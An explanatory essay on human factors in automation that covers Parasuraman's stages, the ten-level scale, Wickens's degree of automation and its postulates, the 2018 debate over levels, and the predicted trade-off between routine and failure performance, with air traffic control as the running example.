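# Degrees of automation: how stage and level combine, and how routine performance trades against performance under failure

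## Stages, levels and failures of automation

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, automation means using a machine to do work that a person did before or could do. Automation is usually partial. An autopilot may hold an altitude while the pilot chooses the route, and a hospital monitor may sound an alarm but leave treatment to the doctor. Researchers describe such systems by which part of the task the machine takes over (the stage) and how much of that part it does (the level). The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues combine the two into a single "degree of automation", and argue that a higher degree improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. The operator is the person who works with the automation and must step in when it fails.

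Air traffic control is a clear example. A controller watches a radar display and keeps aircraft apart, on long-distance routes usually by at least five nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet in height. Two aircraft are in conflict if their present courses will bring them closer than that. A computer aid could highlight the aircraft on converging courses, or calculate where each aircraft will be in a few minutes and warn of a conflict. It could also recommend a manoeuvre, such as a left turn for one of the two, or carry the manoeuvre out by sending the instruction to the cockpit.

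### The ten-level scale

The best-known scale of levels goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Most later writers use a condensed version with ten steps, among them Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Applied to the conflict aid, the steps run as follows:

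1. The computer gives no help. The controller makes every decision and acts on it.
2. The computer lists all the possible manoeuvres.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one manoeuvre.
5. It carries out that manoeuvre if the controller approves.
6. It allows the controller a limited time for a veto, then carries the manoeuvre out.
7. It carries the manoeuvre out and always informs the controller afterwards.
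8. It informs the controller afterwards only on request.
9. It informs the controller afterwards only if its own rules call for a report.
10. It selects and acts alone and takes no account of the controller.

The steps between levels differ in size. At level 5 the automation acts only if the controller consents, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the controller objects. If the controller is distracted, the result is a delay at level 5 but an unexamined manoeuvre at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the controller learns afterwards.

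Every level of the scale above the first concerns choosing an action or carrying it out. An aid that highlights converging aircraft and predicts conflicts, but proposes no manoeuvre, is therefore rated level 1, the same as a bare radar screen, although it may take over the hardest part of the controller's mental work. The scale also combines choice and execution, so it has no level for a controller who picks a manoeuvre unaided and then has the computer transmit it.

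### The four stages

Parasuraman and colleagues divided the task into four classes of function, which roughly follow the steps by which a person handles information: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. They called these classes "types" of automation, though "stages" is now at least as common. Each has its own continuum of levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. In this model, the earlier ten-level scale mainly describes the third stage.

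| Stage | The aid's part in the task | A lower level | A higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathers and sorts the radar data | Highlights converging aircraft and leaves the others in view | Hides every aircraft that it classes as irrelevant |
| Information analysis | Works out what the data mean | Draws the projected path of each aircraft | Reduces all the paths to one warning, with the time left before the conflict |
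| Decision and action selection | Finds a manoeuvre | Lists several manoeuvres | Selects one, which stands unless the controller objects |
| Action implementation | Gets the instruction to the cockpit | Prepares a message for the controller to send | Transmits the message |

A system can automate each of the four stages at a different level. An aid might filter the traffic heavily, predict every conflict, recommend nothing, and transmit whatever instruction the controller enters. Another might leave the search for conflicts entirely to the controller but compute the best way to separate two aircraft once the controller has marked them.

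The stages are less independent in practice than they appear in the table. An aid that recommends a turn must already have predicted the conflict, even if it doesn't display the prediction, so automating a later stage usually means automating the earlier ones too. A precise enough diagnosis can also leave so few options that it is almost a recommendation.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They proposed judging a design first by its effect on human performance, then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

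### Routine performance and three kinds of failure

Routine performance is how well the operator and automation together do the task while the automation works as intended. For the conflict aid, it might be the share of conflicts that the controller resolves in time with the aid running. Failure performance is how well the task is done when the automation fails. "Failure" here covers three different events.

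The aid may stop. The controller then has to find conflicts by eye, as controllers did before the aid existed, and how well that goes is return-to-manual performance. Or the aid may go on running and miss an event: two aircraft converge and no warning appears. The display looks exactly as it does when there is no conflict, and only a controller who is still watching the traffic will catch it. The third possibility is wrong output, such as a warning of a conflict that will never happen, or a recommended turn into the path of a third aircraft. Now the controller does have something to react to, and the danger is that the reaction will be to comply. (Accident investigators have needed further categories, for instance for automation that works as designed in a situation its designers did not foresee.)

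A stop is the easiest of these failures to handle if the operator knows about it, but automation can also stop without notice. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people detect failures, describes a 1968 simulator experiment in which Vreuls and colleagues made the autopilot fail during final approaches. In some runs the autopilot went dead, and in others it drifted by a quarter of a degree per second. The pilots missed 39 of 216 dead failures but 5 of 216 drifts. Without a caution light, they took on average about 16 seconds to detect a dead autopilot and about 7 to detect a drifting one; with the light, they missed fewer failures. Drifts were probably easier to detect because a drifting autopilot soon moves the aircraft off course, while a dead one leaves it roughly where it was for a time. Results on performance under failure are therefore hard to interpret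 without knowing which failure the experimenters staged and whether anything alerted the operator to it.

### The operator's attention and knowledge

Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of the system's current state, what it means and what will happen next. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) follows the usual division into perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a controller perceives that two aircraft are at the same height, comprehends that their courses cross, and projects that they will meet in four minutes. An error in perception causes errors in the other two. The "out of the loop" problem is the loss of one or more of these parts in an operator who supervises an automated task instead of doing it.

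Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers measure it by asking operators to rate it, or by adding a second task, such as pressing a button when an unrelated signal appears. Slow responses to the second task suggest that the main task leaves little spare capacity. Automation often lowers workload, but not always, because the operator may have to supervise the machine, work its controls and check its results.

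Complacency means checking automation too little when it has been reliable so far. According to Gouraud and colleagues, Parasuraman and colleagues produced the first experimental evidence of it in 1993. Non-pilots did a simplified flight task in which they kept a marker on target, managed fuel and watched the engine instruments. When they did all of it by hand, they detected over 70% of the engine malfunctions. They detected far fewer when automation watched the engines and they had only to catch its failures while still doing the other two tasks. Gawron gives figures from what appears to be the same line of work: 70% by hand and under 40% with automation, with pilots at under 60%. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was the only task, so simple laziness or blind faith is a poor explanation. The participants seem to have moved their attention to the tasks that still needed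 it, which is sensible as long as the automation works.

Automation bias is the error of following wrong automated advice, or of missing an event because the automation did not report it. A controller makes the first error by issuing a recommended turn even though the radar plainly shows another aircraft in the way, and the second by overlooking two converging aircraft because no warning came. The second error overlaps with complacency, since poor checking causes the missed event. The first can happen even to someone who has looked at the raw data but given more weight to the computer's answer.

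### Manual against automated control

Researchers compared people with and without automation before they compared degrees of automation. In *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, Ephrath and Young (1981) asked whether the human should be an active part of the control loop or supervise an automatic controller. The answer depends partly on which role lets the human notice a failure sooner.

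In a series of experiments at the University of Illinois, Wickens and Colin Kessel found that a person controlling a system usually detects changes in it better than a person watching an autopilot control it. *The Internal Model*, by Kessel and Wickens, describes the most informative of these experiments. Eighteen male students either steered a cursor after a moving target with a joystick or watched a simulated autopilot steer it. About five times in each 150-second trial, the experimenters made the cursor respond more sluggishly, so that whoever steered had to anticipate more. The students pulled a trigger when they noticed a change. Those who steered detected the changes faster and more accurately than those who watched. The gap was about five times as large as in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which every participant had done both jobs.

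After three days most of the students changed roles. Those who had steered first were better at monitoring than people new to it, while a control group that had monitored from the start gained nothing from its earlier practice. Practice at monitoring gave no reliable advantage to those who switched to steering. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, reported the same one-way transfer in the journal version. They attributed it to a better "internal model", a mental picture of how the system responds, which people build through manual control and keep when they move to monitoring. They had also thought that the feel of the stick gave useful information, but Gawron reports that detection was no worse in a follow-up test with a stick that offered no resistance.

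These experiments measured whether students noticed a change, but not how well they took over afterwards, because the computer restored normal operation as soon as a student responded. The system under the autopilot's control changed while the autopilot itself kept working, and nothing reported the change, so the experiments come closest to the case of the missed event.

Manual control did not always have the advantage, either. Gawron cites a contrary 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry, in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no view of the runway. The pilots took longer to detect a failure in an axis of flight that they controlled by hand than in one that the autopilot controlled, and every failure they missed was in an axis under manual control. To reconcile the results, Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling helps detection if the act of control provides cues to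 the failure and the workload is low enough for the person to use them; otherwise it only takes attention away. This fits both results, since following a cursor takes much less work than landing blind in gusting wind, but it is an after-the-fact conjecture that neither study tested. Ephrath and Curry included partly automated flight, with one axis manual and the other automatic, but they divided the work by axis and not by stage. These studies therefore don't show whether an aid that only predicts conflicts harms a controller's performance less than one that also resolves them.

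*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes. She argued that a designer who thinks people are unreliable tries to remove the operator, but leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator must then watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes operators less able to do either.

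An operator who takes over from automation needs skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while novices overshoot and have to correct. After long enough as a monitor, an expert controls the process like a novice. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time, and because something is probably wrong with the process, the job requires more skill than usual.

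According to the vigilance research she cited, even motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) raised the same worry about a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

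Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment and argues from other people's studies and industrial experience. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The transfer results of Kessel and Wickens support this concern. She proposed regular spells of manual control or practice on simulators, and noted that the most successful systems, where operators rarely need to step in, might require the most spending on training. Most of her argument concerns operators who have given up control altogether, but she also briefly discussed systems in which a computer advises and a person acts. An operator who follows advice, she wrote, reacts more slowly than one who works out the action unaided, and gets no practice in working it out.

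## How stage and level combine into a degree of automation

Parasuraman and colleagues describe a system by four levels of automation, one for each stage. To test whether more automation helps or harms the operator, an experimenter also needs a way to tell which of two systems is more automated. Wickens, Li, Santamaria, Sebok and Sarter proposed the degree of automation for this purpose in 2010. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, quote the definition: a designer can reach a higher degree "by both higher levels within a stage and by including later stages".

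Manzey and colleagues explain this with alarms. A master alarm signals only that something is wrong. An alarm that identifies the specific problem has a higher degree of automation, although both alarms support the same stage, information analysis. A system that also recommends a response has a higher degree still, because it extends to action selection. The first increase in degree comes from a change of level and the second from a change of stage.

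### The three postulates

Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey turned the definition into explicit rules in 2014, because they needed to rank the systems in 18 experiments for a meta-analysis. They asked readers to accept three postulates, each on the condition that all other factors are equal:

1. A higher level of automation is more automation.
2. A later stage of automation is more automation.
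3. A combination of higher levels and a greater number of automated stages is more automation.

They presented the last postulate as a consequence of the other two. Part of it follows from the first alone, because if "manual" counts as the lowest level, automating one more stage means raising the level of that stage.

The resulting scale is ordinal, so it gives the order of the systems but not the distances between them. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems separately in each experiment, starting from 0 for manual work, so a system ranked 2 in one experiment may be less automated than a system ranked 1 in another.

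They argued that the ordering holds as long as people agree on the postulates, which they did not derive from measurement, and that researchers already make these assumptions when they call one system more automated than another. This is a reasonable defence of a convention, but it leaves open what "degree of automation" is a quantity of. Onnasch and colleagues described the underlying continuum both as an increase in the machine's autonomy and responsibility and as a decrease in the human's physical and mental work. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, emphasised how much of the human's work the automation replaces.

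Autonomy and relief from work usually increase together, but not always. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others with two aids for handling faults in a simulated process. One aid diagnosed the fault and recommended actions. The other also carried out the actions unless the operator vetoed them. The second aid clearly had more autonomy, yet its operators spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues thought the results hard to interpret because practice effects were strong and because operators had only a fixed interval for the veto, so the two conditions also differed in time pressure. The experiment illustrates how hard it is to meet the "all other factors equal" condition, since a designer can rarely raise the level of automation without also changing the operator's timing, display or duties.

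### Four comparisons

Onnasch and colleagues illustrated the postulates with four cases, each comparing two systems. They drew each system as a profile across the four stages, with the level at each stage being manual, low or high. Numbering these levels 0, 1 and 2 turns a profile into a row of four numbers, in the order information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. A bare radar screen is (0, 0, 0, 0). The table applies the four cases to the conflict aid for air traffic controllers.

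| Case | System A | System B | More automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure levels | Draws the projected path of each aircraft (0, 1, 0, 0) | Gives one warning with the time left before the conflict (0, 2, 0, 0) | B |
| Pure stages | Gives one warning (0, 2, 0, 0) | Selects a manoeuvre for two aircraft that the controller has marked (0, 0, 2, 0) | B |
| Aggregation | Draws projected paths (0, 1, 0, 0) | Gives one warning and selects a manoeuvre (0, 2, 2, 0) | B |
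| Confound | Gives one warning (0, 2, 0, 0) | Draws projected paths and lists several manoeuvres (0, 1, 1, 0) | No ranking |

In the pure-levels case, the two aids support the same stage and differ only in how much of it they do. In the pure-stages case, they work at the same level on different stages, and system B has more automation because selecting an action comes later than analysing information. The aggregation case compares an aid that supports an earlier stage at a lower level with one that supports a later stage at a higher level, so the second aid has more automation by both measures.

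The confound is between a higher level at an earlier stage and a lower level at a later stage. System A does more of the analysis, while system B goes further along the task. Ranking them requires knowing whether the step from low to high in analysis is bigger or smaller than the step from manual to low in action selection. An ordinal scale can't show this, because the numbers 0, 1 and 2 give only the order of the levels, and any other rising numbers would do as well. If the numbers for the four stages are added up, the ranking therefore depends on which numbers are chosen. With 0, 1 and 2, both systems score 2. With 0, 1 and 3, system A scores 3 and system B scores 2. With 0, 2 and 3, system A scores 3 and system B scores 4.

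An interval scale with the same unit for all four stages would settle the matter. Equal differences between numbers on an interval scale stand for equal differences in the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius, and the shared unit would make a step in analysis comparable to a step in action selection. Onnasch and colleagues doubted that anyone had built such a scale, or could. The problem did not affect their own ranking, since none of the 18 experiments compared two systems of the confounded type. But designers commonly have to choose between giving an operator strong support in understanding a situation and giving modest support in deciding what to do about it, and these two options can't be ranked by degree of automation.

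### How partial the ordering is

If each of the four stages has three levels, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible profiles and 81 × 80 / 2 = 3,240 pairs of profiles to compare under the ordering. This calculation is an illustration and comes from none of the papers.

The least controversial way to rank a pair of systems is level-by-level dominance, under which system B has more automation than system A if its level is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. With three possible levels, each stage has nine combinations of a level for A and a level for B, and B is at least as high in six of them. Across four stages, this makes 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 combinations. The two profiles are identical in 81 of these, which leaves 1,215 ranked pairs, or 37.5% of the 3,240 pairs of different profiles. The other 2,025 pairs are unranked because A is higher at one or more stages and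 B is higher at others.

The later-stage postulate extends the ordering. On a strict reading, it means that exchanging the levels of two stages gives a system with more automation if the higher level was at the earlier stage. The pure-stages case is one such exchange, from (0, 2, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 2, 0). Dominance and exchange, applied repeatedly in any order, together rank 2,226 of the 3,240 pairs (68.7%), but they leave the confounded pairs unranked.

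So the postulate adds about a thousand pairs, but each depends on a judgement that dominance does not require. Onnasch and colleagues mention that in a hospital, a computer might diagnose a patient and leave the treatment to the doctor, or the doctor might make the diagnosis and the computer choose the treatment. Their later-stage postulate ranks the second arrangement as more automated. A doctor who finds diagnosis hard, and treatment a matter of looking up the standard drug, could reasonably disagree.

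The postulate is plausible if we assume that later-stage automation usually includes the earlier stages, which Onnasch and colleagues found typical of the literature. The realistic comparison is then between (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2, 0), which we can rank by dominance alone. The three aids that Manzey and colleagues compared follow this pattern. Each helped an operator manage the air supply of a simulated space capsule. The first diagnosed faults, the second added a list of the necessary actions, and the third also carried out the actions once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. Because each aid includes the functions of the one before, we can rank them without deciding whether choosing is "more" than diagnosing.

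The weaker form of the assumption is that a system that automates a stage also automates every earlier stage to some level. The stronger form is that it automates every earlier stage to at least the same level. Either form rules out most of the 81 profiles.

| Profiles allowed | Rule for ranking | Number of profiles | Pairs | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Dominance | 81 | 3,240 | 1,215 (37.5%) |
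| All | Dominance and exchange | 81 | 3,240 | 2,226 (68.7%) |
| Every earlier stage automated to some level | Dominance | 31 | 465 | 270 (58.1%) |
| Every earlier stage automated to at least the same level | Dominance | 15 | 105 | 90 (85.7%) |

These percentages weight every profile equally, including some that nobody would build, so they do not estimate how often a designer could rank two systems. They do show that if automation accumulates from the early stages onwards, at levels that never rise from one stage to the next, the degree of automation is nearly a complete ranking and hardly needs the later-stage postulate. If systems skip stages, most of the ranking beyond dominance depends on that postulate. The confound remains even in the most favourable row. An aid that hides irrelevant aircraft but predicts nothing, (2, 0, 0, 0), cannot be ranked against an aid that highlights converging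 aircraft and draws their paths, (1, 1, 0, 0).

A single ranking loses information even where it works. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) on military command decisions, with one aid that supplied information and three that supported the decision at different levels. If the four aids are ranked by degree from 1 to 4, the step from 1 to 2 is a change of stage, and the next two steps are changes of level. A correlation between degree and performance across all four would combine the two kinds of change, so it would not show whether one of them had produced most of the effect.

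### The debate of 2018

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a 2018 issue to whether such schemes are useful at all. Most contributors used "levels of automation" to mean the whole family of schemes, with or without separate stages. Their objections also apply to the degree of automation, because it combines levels with stages.

David Kaber, then at North Carolina State University, wrote the lead article. He had helped Mica Endsley develop one of the taxonomies of levels. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, a summary of the issue, he noted criticisms that designers should not use some of the levels, that a level does not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that levels don't address the right design question. The criticism about responsibility is valid. If a recommended turn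 goes ahead because the controller did not veto it in time, the level describes how the turn came about but not who is responsible for it.

Kaber wanted to repair the framework. In his 2019 slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, he summarised his 2018 position: researchers needed descriptive accounts of how people respond to each level, which they could use to build more detailed frameworks for design. His example was the scale of driving automation published by the engineering society SAE and used by the car industry. At SAE's Level 3, "conditional automation", the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver takes over on request. Kaber described the driver as having more to do at that level than SAE did, particularly in navigating, monitoring the road and the system, and intervening.

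Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of process control, thought the framework was beyond repair. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they agreed with much of Kaber's diagnosis. By their account, he conceded that individual experiments had produced inconsistent results and that models based on human information processing might not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He still defended the taxonomies on the grounds that they are handy and that researchers should not discard the best thing they can offer designers until they have a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts poorly is not handy, least of all for designing safety-critical systems, and that the lack of an alternative is no reason to trust a theory that the evidence does not support.

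Their case rests on predictive value. They granted that the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues supports predictions about simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. Only four of its 18 experiments had participants who were not students, however, and in those four, together with a nuclear simulator study of their own, they found little sign of the predicted effects. They also had "lingering questions" about whether the ranking method could support conclusions about the effects of degree at all. Wickens and his co-authors later accepted part of this. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, called the lack of real operators in complex settings an obvious drawback of the meta-analysis and described the applicability of their model to such work as an open issue. ("DOA" is the degree of automation, and the "lumberjack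 effect" is Wickens's name for the trade-off between routine and failure performance.)

Poor prediction in control rooms would count against the theory about how a higher degree affects performance, without making the ranking itself meaningless. But Jamieson and Skraaning also made an argument that bears on the construct. They quoted a 1985 review by Price of methods for dividing work between people and machines. Those methods required large amounts of data on human performance, calibrated to each new design, and Price wrote that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will". More than thirty years later, Jamieson and Skraaning thought he had been right. Kaber's finer descriptions would need still more data. After 65 years of weak predictions, Jamieson and Skraaning suspected that the concepts were at fault, not a shortage of facts.

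To judge whether the benefits of automation in routine operation outweigh the harm from its failures, a designer needs to know roughly how large each is and how often failures happen. The degree of automation is an ordinal ranking, so it can at most show whether the benefits and harm will increase or decrease.

Jamieson and Skraaning supported their argument with two cases from practice. In 2013, a working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration reported that several airlines had at first defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy in their policies. After some experience in training and operations, those airlines concluded that no linear hierarchy existed. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle, the flight director (which displays steering guidance) and the flight management computer independently and in many combinations. The airlines rewrote their policies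 so that pilots could use whatever combination suited the situation. In the second case, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil drilling company Schlumberger, told a 2014 workshop of the Society of Petroleum Engineers that a technical section had reviewed Sheridan and Verplank's scale and Endsley and Kaber's scale over its previous five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone in the room found the concept useful, and nobody said yes.

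The airline case is stronger evidence than one unanswered question at a workshop, but both concern a single scale of levels, which Parasuraman and colleagues had already replaced with four, one for each stage. Four scales would only partly have helped the airlines. An autopilot that steers and an automatic throttle that sets the thrust both belong mainly to action implementation, so a profile with one level per stage does not distinguish an aircraft with only the autopilot engaged from one with only the automatic throttle engaged. Distinguishing them would require a separate profile for each function. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated this remedy and warned that with enough hierarchies, researchers would end up describing each system as a unique case and lose the general predictions that made levels attractive.

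They also listed design questions about highly automated nuclear plants for which they had found no useful guidance in the research on levels. Should operators deal with many automatic agents, each in charge of a component, or with one agent that represents them all? Should one crew member handle communication with the automation, or should the whole crew share it? Neither question is about how much the automation does, so two systems with identical profiles could differ in both respects.

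In another reply to Kaber, Christopher Miller objected to dividing automation into levels at all. He argued that the relationships between people and automation vary continuously and in many dimensions, and that any set of levels cuts this space into blocks and treats everything inside a block as alike. His earlier report, *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, similarly described a level as a label for a range of relatively homogeneous relationships. His counterexample was an e-mail filter. Assigning a single level to the whole filter misrepresents what it does and how it interacts with the user, and so does assigning a level to each information-processing stage of its components. For example, a filter might delete some messages without notice, move others to a junk folder for the user to review, and flag the rest. It then works at several levels within the same stage,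 depending on the message.

Even without the confound between stages, two systems can be hard to rank by level. If one filter silently deletes a few messages and another moves many to a folder that the user can check, it is unclear which has the higher level, even though both do the same kind of work at the same stage. The pure-levels comparison is therefore safe only if each system behaves uniformly within a stage, although it looks like the safest of the four. Researchers can ensure this in an experiment by how they build the aids, but products in daily use are often less uniform.

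Miller thought that levels would be useful if they removed distracting detail and exposed the underlying relationships, but that researchers did not yet know enough about human-automation interaction to tell which details were safe to remove. Researchers would therefore need the better models that Kaber wanted before they could define a good set of levels.

Sheridan, whose scale with Verplank started the tradition, was also doubtful. In his comment on Kaber's article, as quoted by EE World Online, he wrote that a science of dividing functions between human and machine "may be an unachievable objective", and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. John Lee, another contributor, thought designers of autonomous vehicles might gain more from considering several perspectives than from refining the single question of "who does what".

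Wickens defended the concept in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, published online in 2017. He traced the origins of stages and levels and argued that simplifications and elaborations of the degree-of-automation model could answer some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. His 2021 talk is an example of both. It reduces the four stages to two, situation assessment and decision, and gives each a low and a high level. Applied to a system that prevents collisions between aircraft, this produces four designs:

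- The display shows all the nearby aircraft (assessment, low level).
- It shows only the aircraft most likely to be the greatest threat (assessment, high level).
- The system offers possible actions, such as a climb or a left turn (decision, low level).
- The system makes the decision, and sometimes executes it (decision, high level).

The four designs form six pairs, and the postulates rank five of them. They can't rank the display that shows only the greatest threat against the system that offers a choice of actions, because of the same confound as before. In the talk, Wickens also adds transparency, a factor that the degree of automation leaves out. A transparent system explains what it is doing and why, or gives a clear view of the raw data it works from. If two systems have the same degree of automation, Wickens expects the more transparent one to leave the operator better prepared for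 a failure. This partly answers the complaint that research on levels offers designers only one thing to adjust.

The simplification makes the concept easier to apply, because a designer can usually tell without a fine scale whether an aid describes the situation or proposes an action. But the horizontal axis of the general trade-off graph that Wickens draws later in the talk has only two positions, support for situation assessment and support for decisions. Degree means the same thing as stage in that graph, so the graph doesn't predict what happens when an aid's level rises while its stage stays the same.

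## The predicted trade-off between routine and failure performance

The graph in Wickens's talk simplifies an earlier figure, which he and his co-authors published with their meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The earlier figure has four curves. As the degree of automation increases, routine performance rises, while workload, situation awareness and failure performance fall. The curves show what the researchers expected to find and contain no data.

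Wickens named the lumberjack effect after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The standing tree represents automation that works, and the fall represents a failure. Wickens's argument has five steps. Automation improves performance or lowers workload, because otherwise nobody would use it. It can fail, either by breaking or by behaving in a way the operator did not expect. When it fails, the operator may respond poorly. A higher degree of automation increases both the benefit and the harm, which is the lumberjack effect itself. Finally, a transparent design can reduce the harm.

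In the analogy, a harder fall could mean a bigger drop from routine to failure performance, or it could mean lower failure performance. Suppose controllers resolve 80% of conflicts with a low-degree aid and 95% with a high-degree aid, but 60% with either aid when it fails. The drop grows from 20 to 35 percentage points, but the controllers handle the failure equally well in both cases, so a designer would have no reason to avoid the high-degree aid. There is a trade-off only if failure performance itself is worse with the high-degree aid, for example 50% instead of 60%. The four curves show this stronger prediction.

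### From less work to a worse response

According to the theory, failure performance declines at higher degrees of automation because operators have less to do. They turn their spare attention to other tasks and check the automated one less often, so they know less about its state. When the automation fails, they notice late or misunderstand what is wrong, and they respond slowly or wrongly.

The first link is true almost by definition, except where the automation creates new work. Researchers can check it with workload ratings, which tend to fall as the degree of automation rises, though less consistently than the definition implies.

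Operators choose to shift their attention, and they need something else to attend to. A controller with no other duties could spend the spare time watching the aid. The early experiments on complacency fit this, since people detected failures as well as before when supervising the automation was their only task. The researchers inferred attention from detection rates, whereas eye tracking measures where people look. Wickens claims that people look less at an automated process as the degree of automation rises, and he examined this in an experiment with a simulated robotic arm.

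According to Wickens, operators who look less at the process perceive less of what is happening, and they may also fail to understand what the automation is doing. He attributes the poor understanding to the lack of transparency in many displays and to the loss of the "generation effect", the tendency to remember what we produced ourselves better than what we were given. For example, a controller who works out a left turn is more likely to remember it than one who accepts it from a computer.

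The two reasons call for different remedies. If operators lose track because they no longer choose the actions, the designer has to give some choices back to them, which lowers the degree of automation and gives up part of the routine benefit. If the cause is an opaque display, a better one could improve failure performance without reducing routine performance, which Wickens calls a "free lunch". The generation effect is also one reason to expect the greatest losses at the critical boundary, where automation begins to select actions.

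Researchers can measure operators' situation awareness by asking them questions during the task, such as what the relative altitude of a particular flight is. In the meta-analysis, situation awareness fell as the degree of automation rose. Wickens concedes that the effect was weak, though statistically significant, and that a correlation does not establish a cause. He and his co-authors also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor situation awareness. Because these errors are themselves instances of poor failure performance, the supposed cause partly overlaps with its effect.

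Researchers can observe the response, the last item in the chain, directly by counting collisions or unresolved conflicts. They have measured every item, from workload to response, but have mostly assumed that each one causes the next. A typical experiment changes the degree of automation and records several outcomes, which could all change together without one causing another. A better test of whether poor knowledge causes poor responses would change what operators know while keeping the degree of automation the same, for example by giving some of them a more transparent display.

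A higher degree of automation could also worsen failure performance without any loss of situation awareness. Wickens's explanation includes Bainbridge's point that operators' skills fade, though they fade too slowly for an experiment of a few hours to show it. A high degree of automation can also do damage before anyone reacts. If the conflict aid only recommends a bad turn, the aircraft stays on course until the controller issues the instruction. But an aid that transmits the turn itself leaves the controller to notice the mistake and reverse it in time. An equally attentive controller could do worse with the second aid because it leaves less time to respond.

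The importance of each link also depends on the kind of failure. Checking matters most when the aid misses a conflict, while knowledge of the traffic and manual skill matter most when an alarm announces that the aid has stopped. Wickens predicts that operators will respond worst to the first failure, because they do not expect one. Operators are probably more careful afterwards, so an experiment that averages over many failures may underestimate the effect.

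All the links concern one person's attention, memory and skill. Kaber doubted that such factors alone could explain how people work with automation, as did Jamieson and Skraaning. In a control room, for instance, a colleague might notice a failure that the operator missed, or a written procedure might require a check that the operator would otherwise have skipped. The theory doesn't predict how much such safeguards would flatten the failure curve.

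### The shape of the curves

Even if all four curves go in the predicted direction, a designer can't tell from their directions alone which degree of automation to choose. The choice depends on the curves' shapes, especially that of the failure curve.

Wickens and his co-authors drew failure performance as flat up to a high degree of automation and declining only beyond that. If this is right, the best choice is the highest degree before the decline, because the operator gets nearly all of the routine benefit and the lower workload, and does no worse in a failure. If failure performance instead falls steadily from the lowest degree upwards, each increase in degree improves routine performance and worsens failure performance, so the best choice depends on how often the automation fails and how serious the consequences of a failure are.

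Calling one of these shapes "flat" is meaningful on an ordinal scale, because it means only that failure performance is the same at one degree as at the next. "Steep" and "straight" have no clear meaning, because the distance between two degrees is unknown. Drawing the same systems further apart on the horizontal axis would turn a steep decline into a gentle one. A designer can avoid this problem by comparing the gains and losses of particular systems without placing them on an axis.

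### Weighing routine gains against losses under failure

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a method for making a related choice, whether a person or a machine should detect failures in a system. It uses expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The designer needs to know how often the person and the machine would each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how often failures occur, and the benefits of right decisions and the harm from wrong ones. They noted that the method could also be used to compare modes of automation.

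A simple rule for comparing two degrees follows from the same idea. Let *p* be the probability that the automation fails in a given case, *G* the gain over manual work in a routine case, and *L* the loss in a failure. The expected value per case is then

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*.

Suppose that a high-degree aid gains 10 units in each routine case and loses 200 in each failure, while a low-degree aid gains 6 and loses 80. These numbers are invented. The high-degree aid gains 4 units more when all goes well and loses 120 more when it fails, so it is better only if

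(1 − *p*) × 4 > *p* × 120,

which means that *p* must be below 4/124, or about 3.2%. In other words, there must be more than 30 routine cases for every failure. In general, the limit is the extra gain divided by the sum of the extra gain and the extra loss.

| Probability of failure | High-degree aid | Low-degree aid | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9 | 5.1 | High degree |
| 3.2% | 3.2 | 3.2 | Either aid |
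| 5% | −0.5 | 1.7 | Low degree |
| 10% | −11.0 | −2.6 | Manual work |

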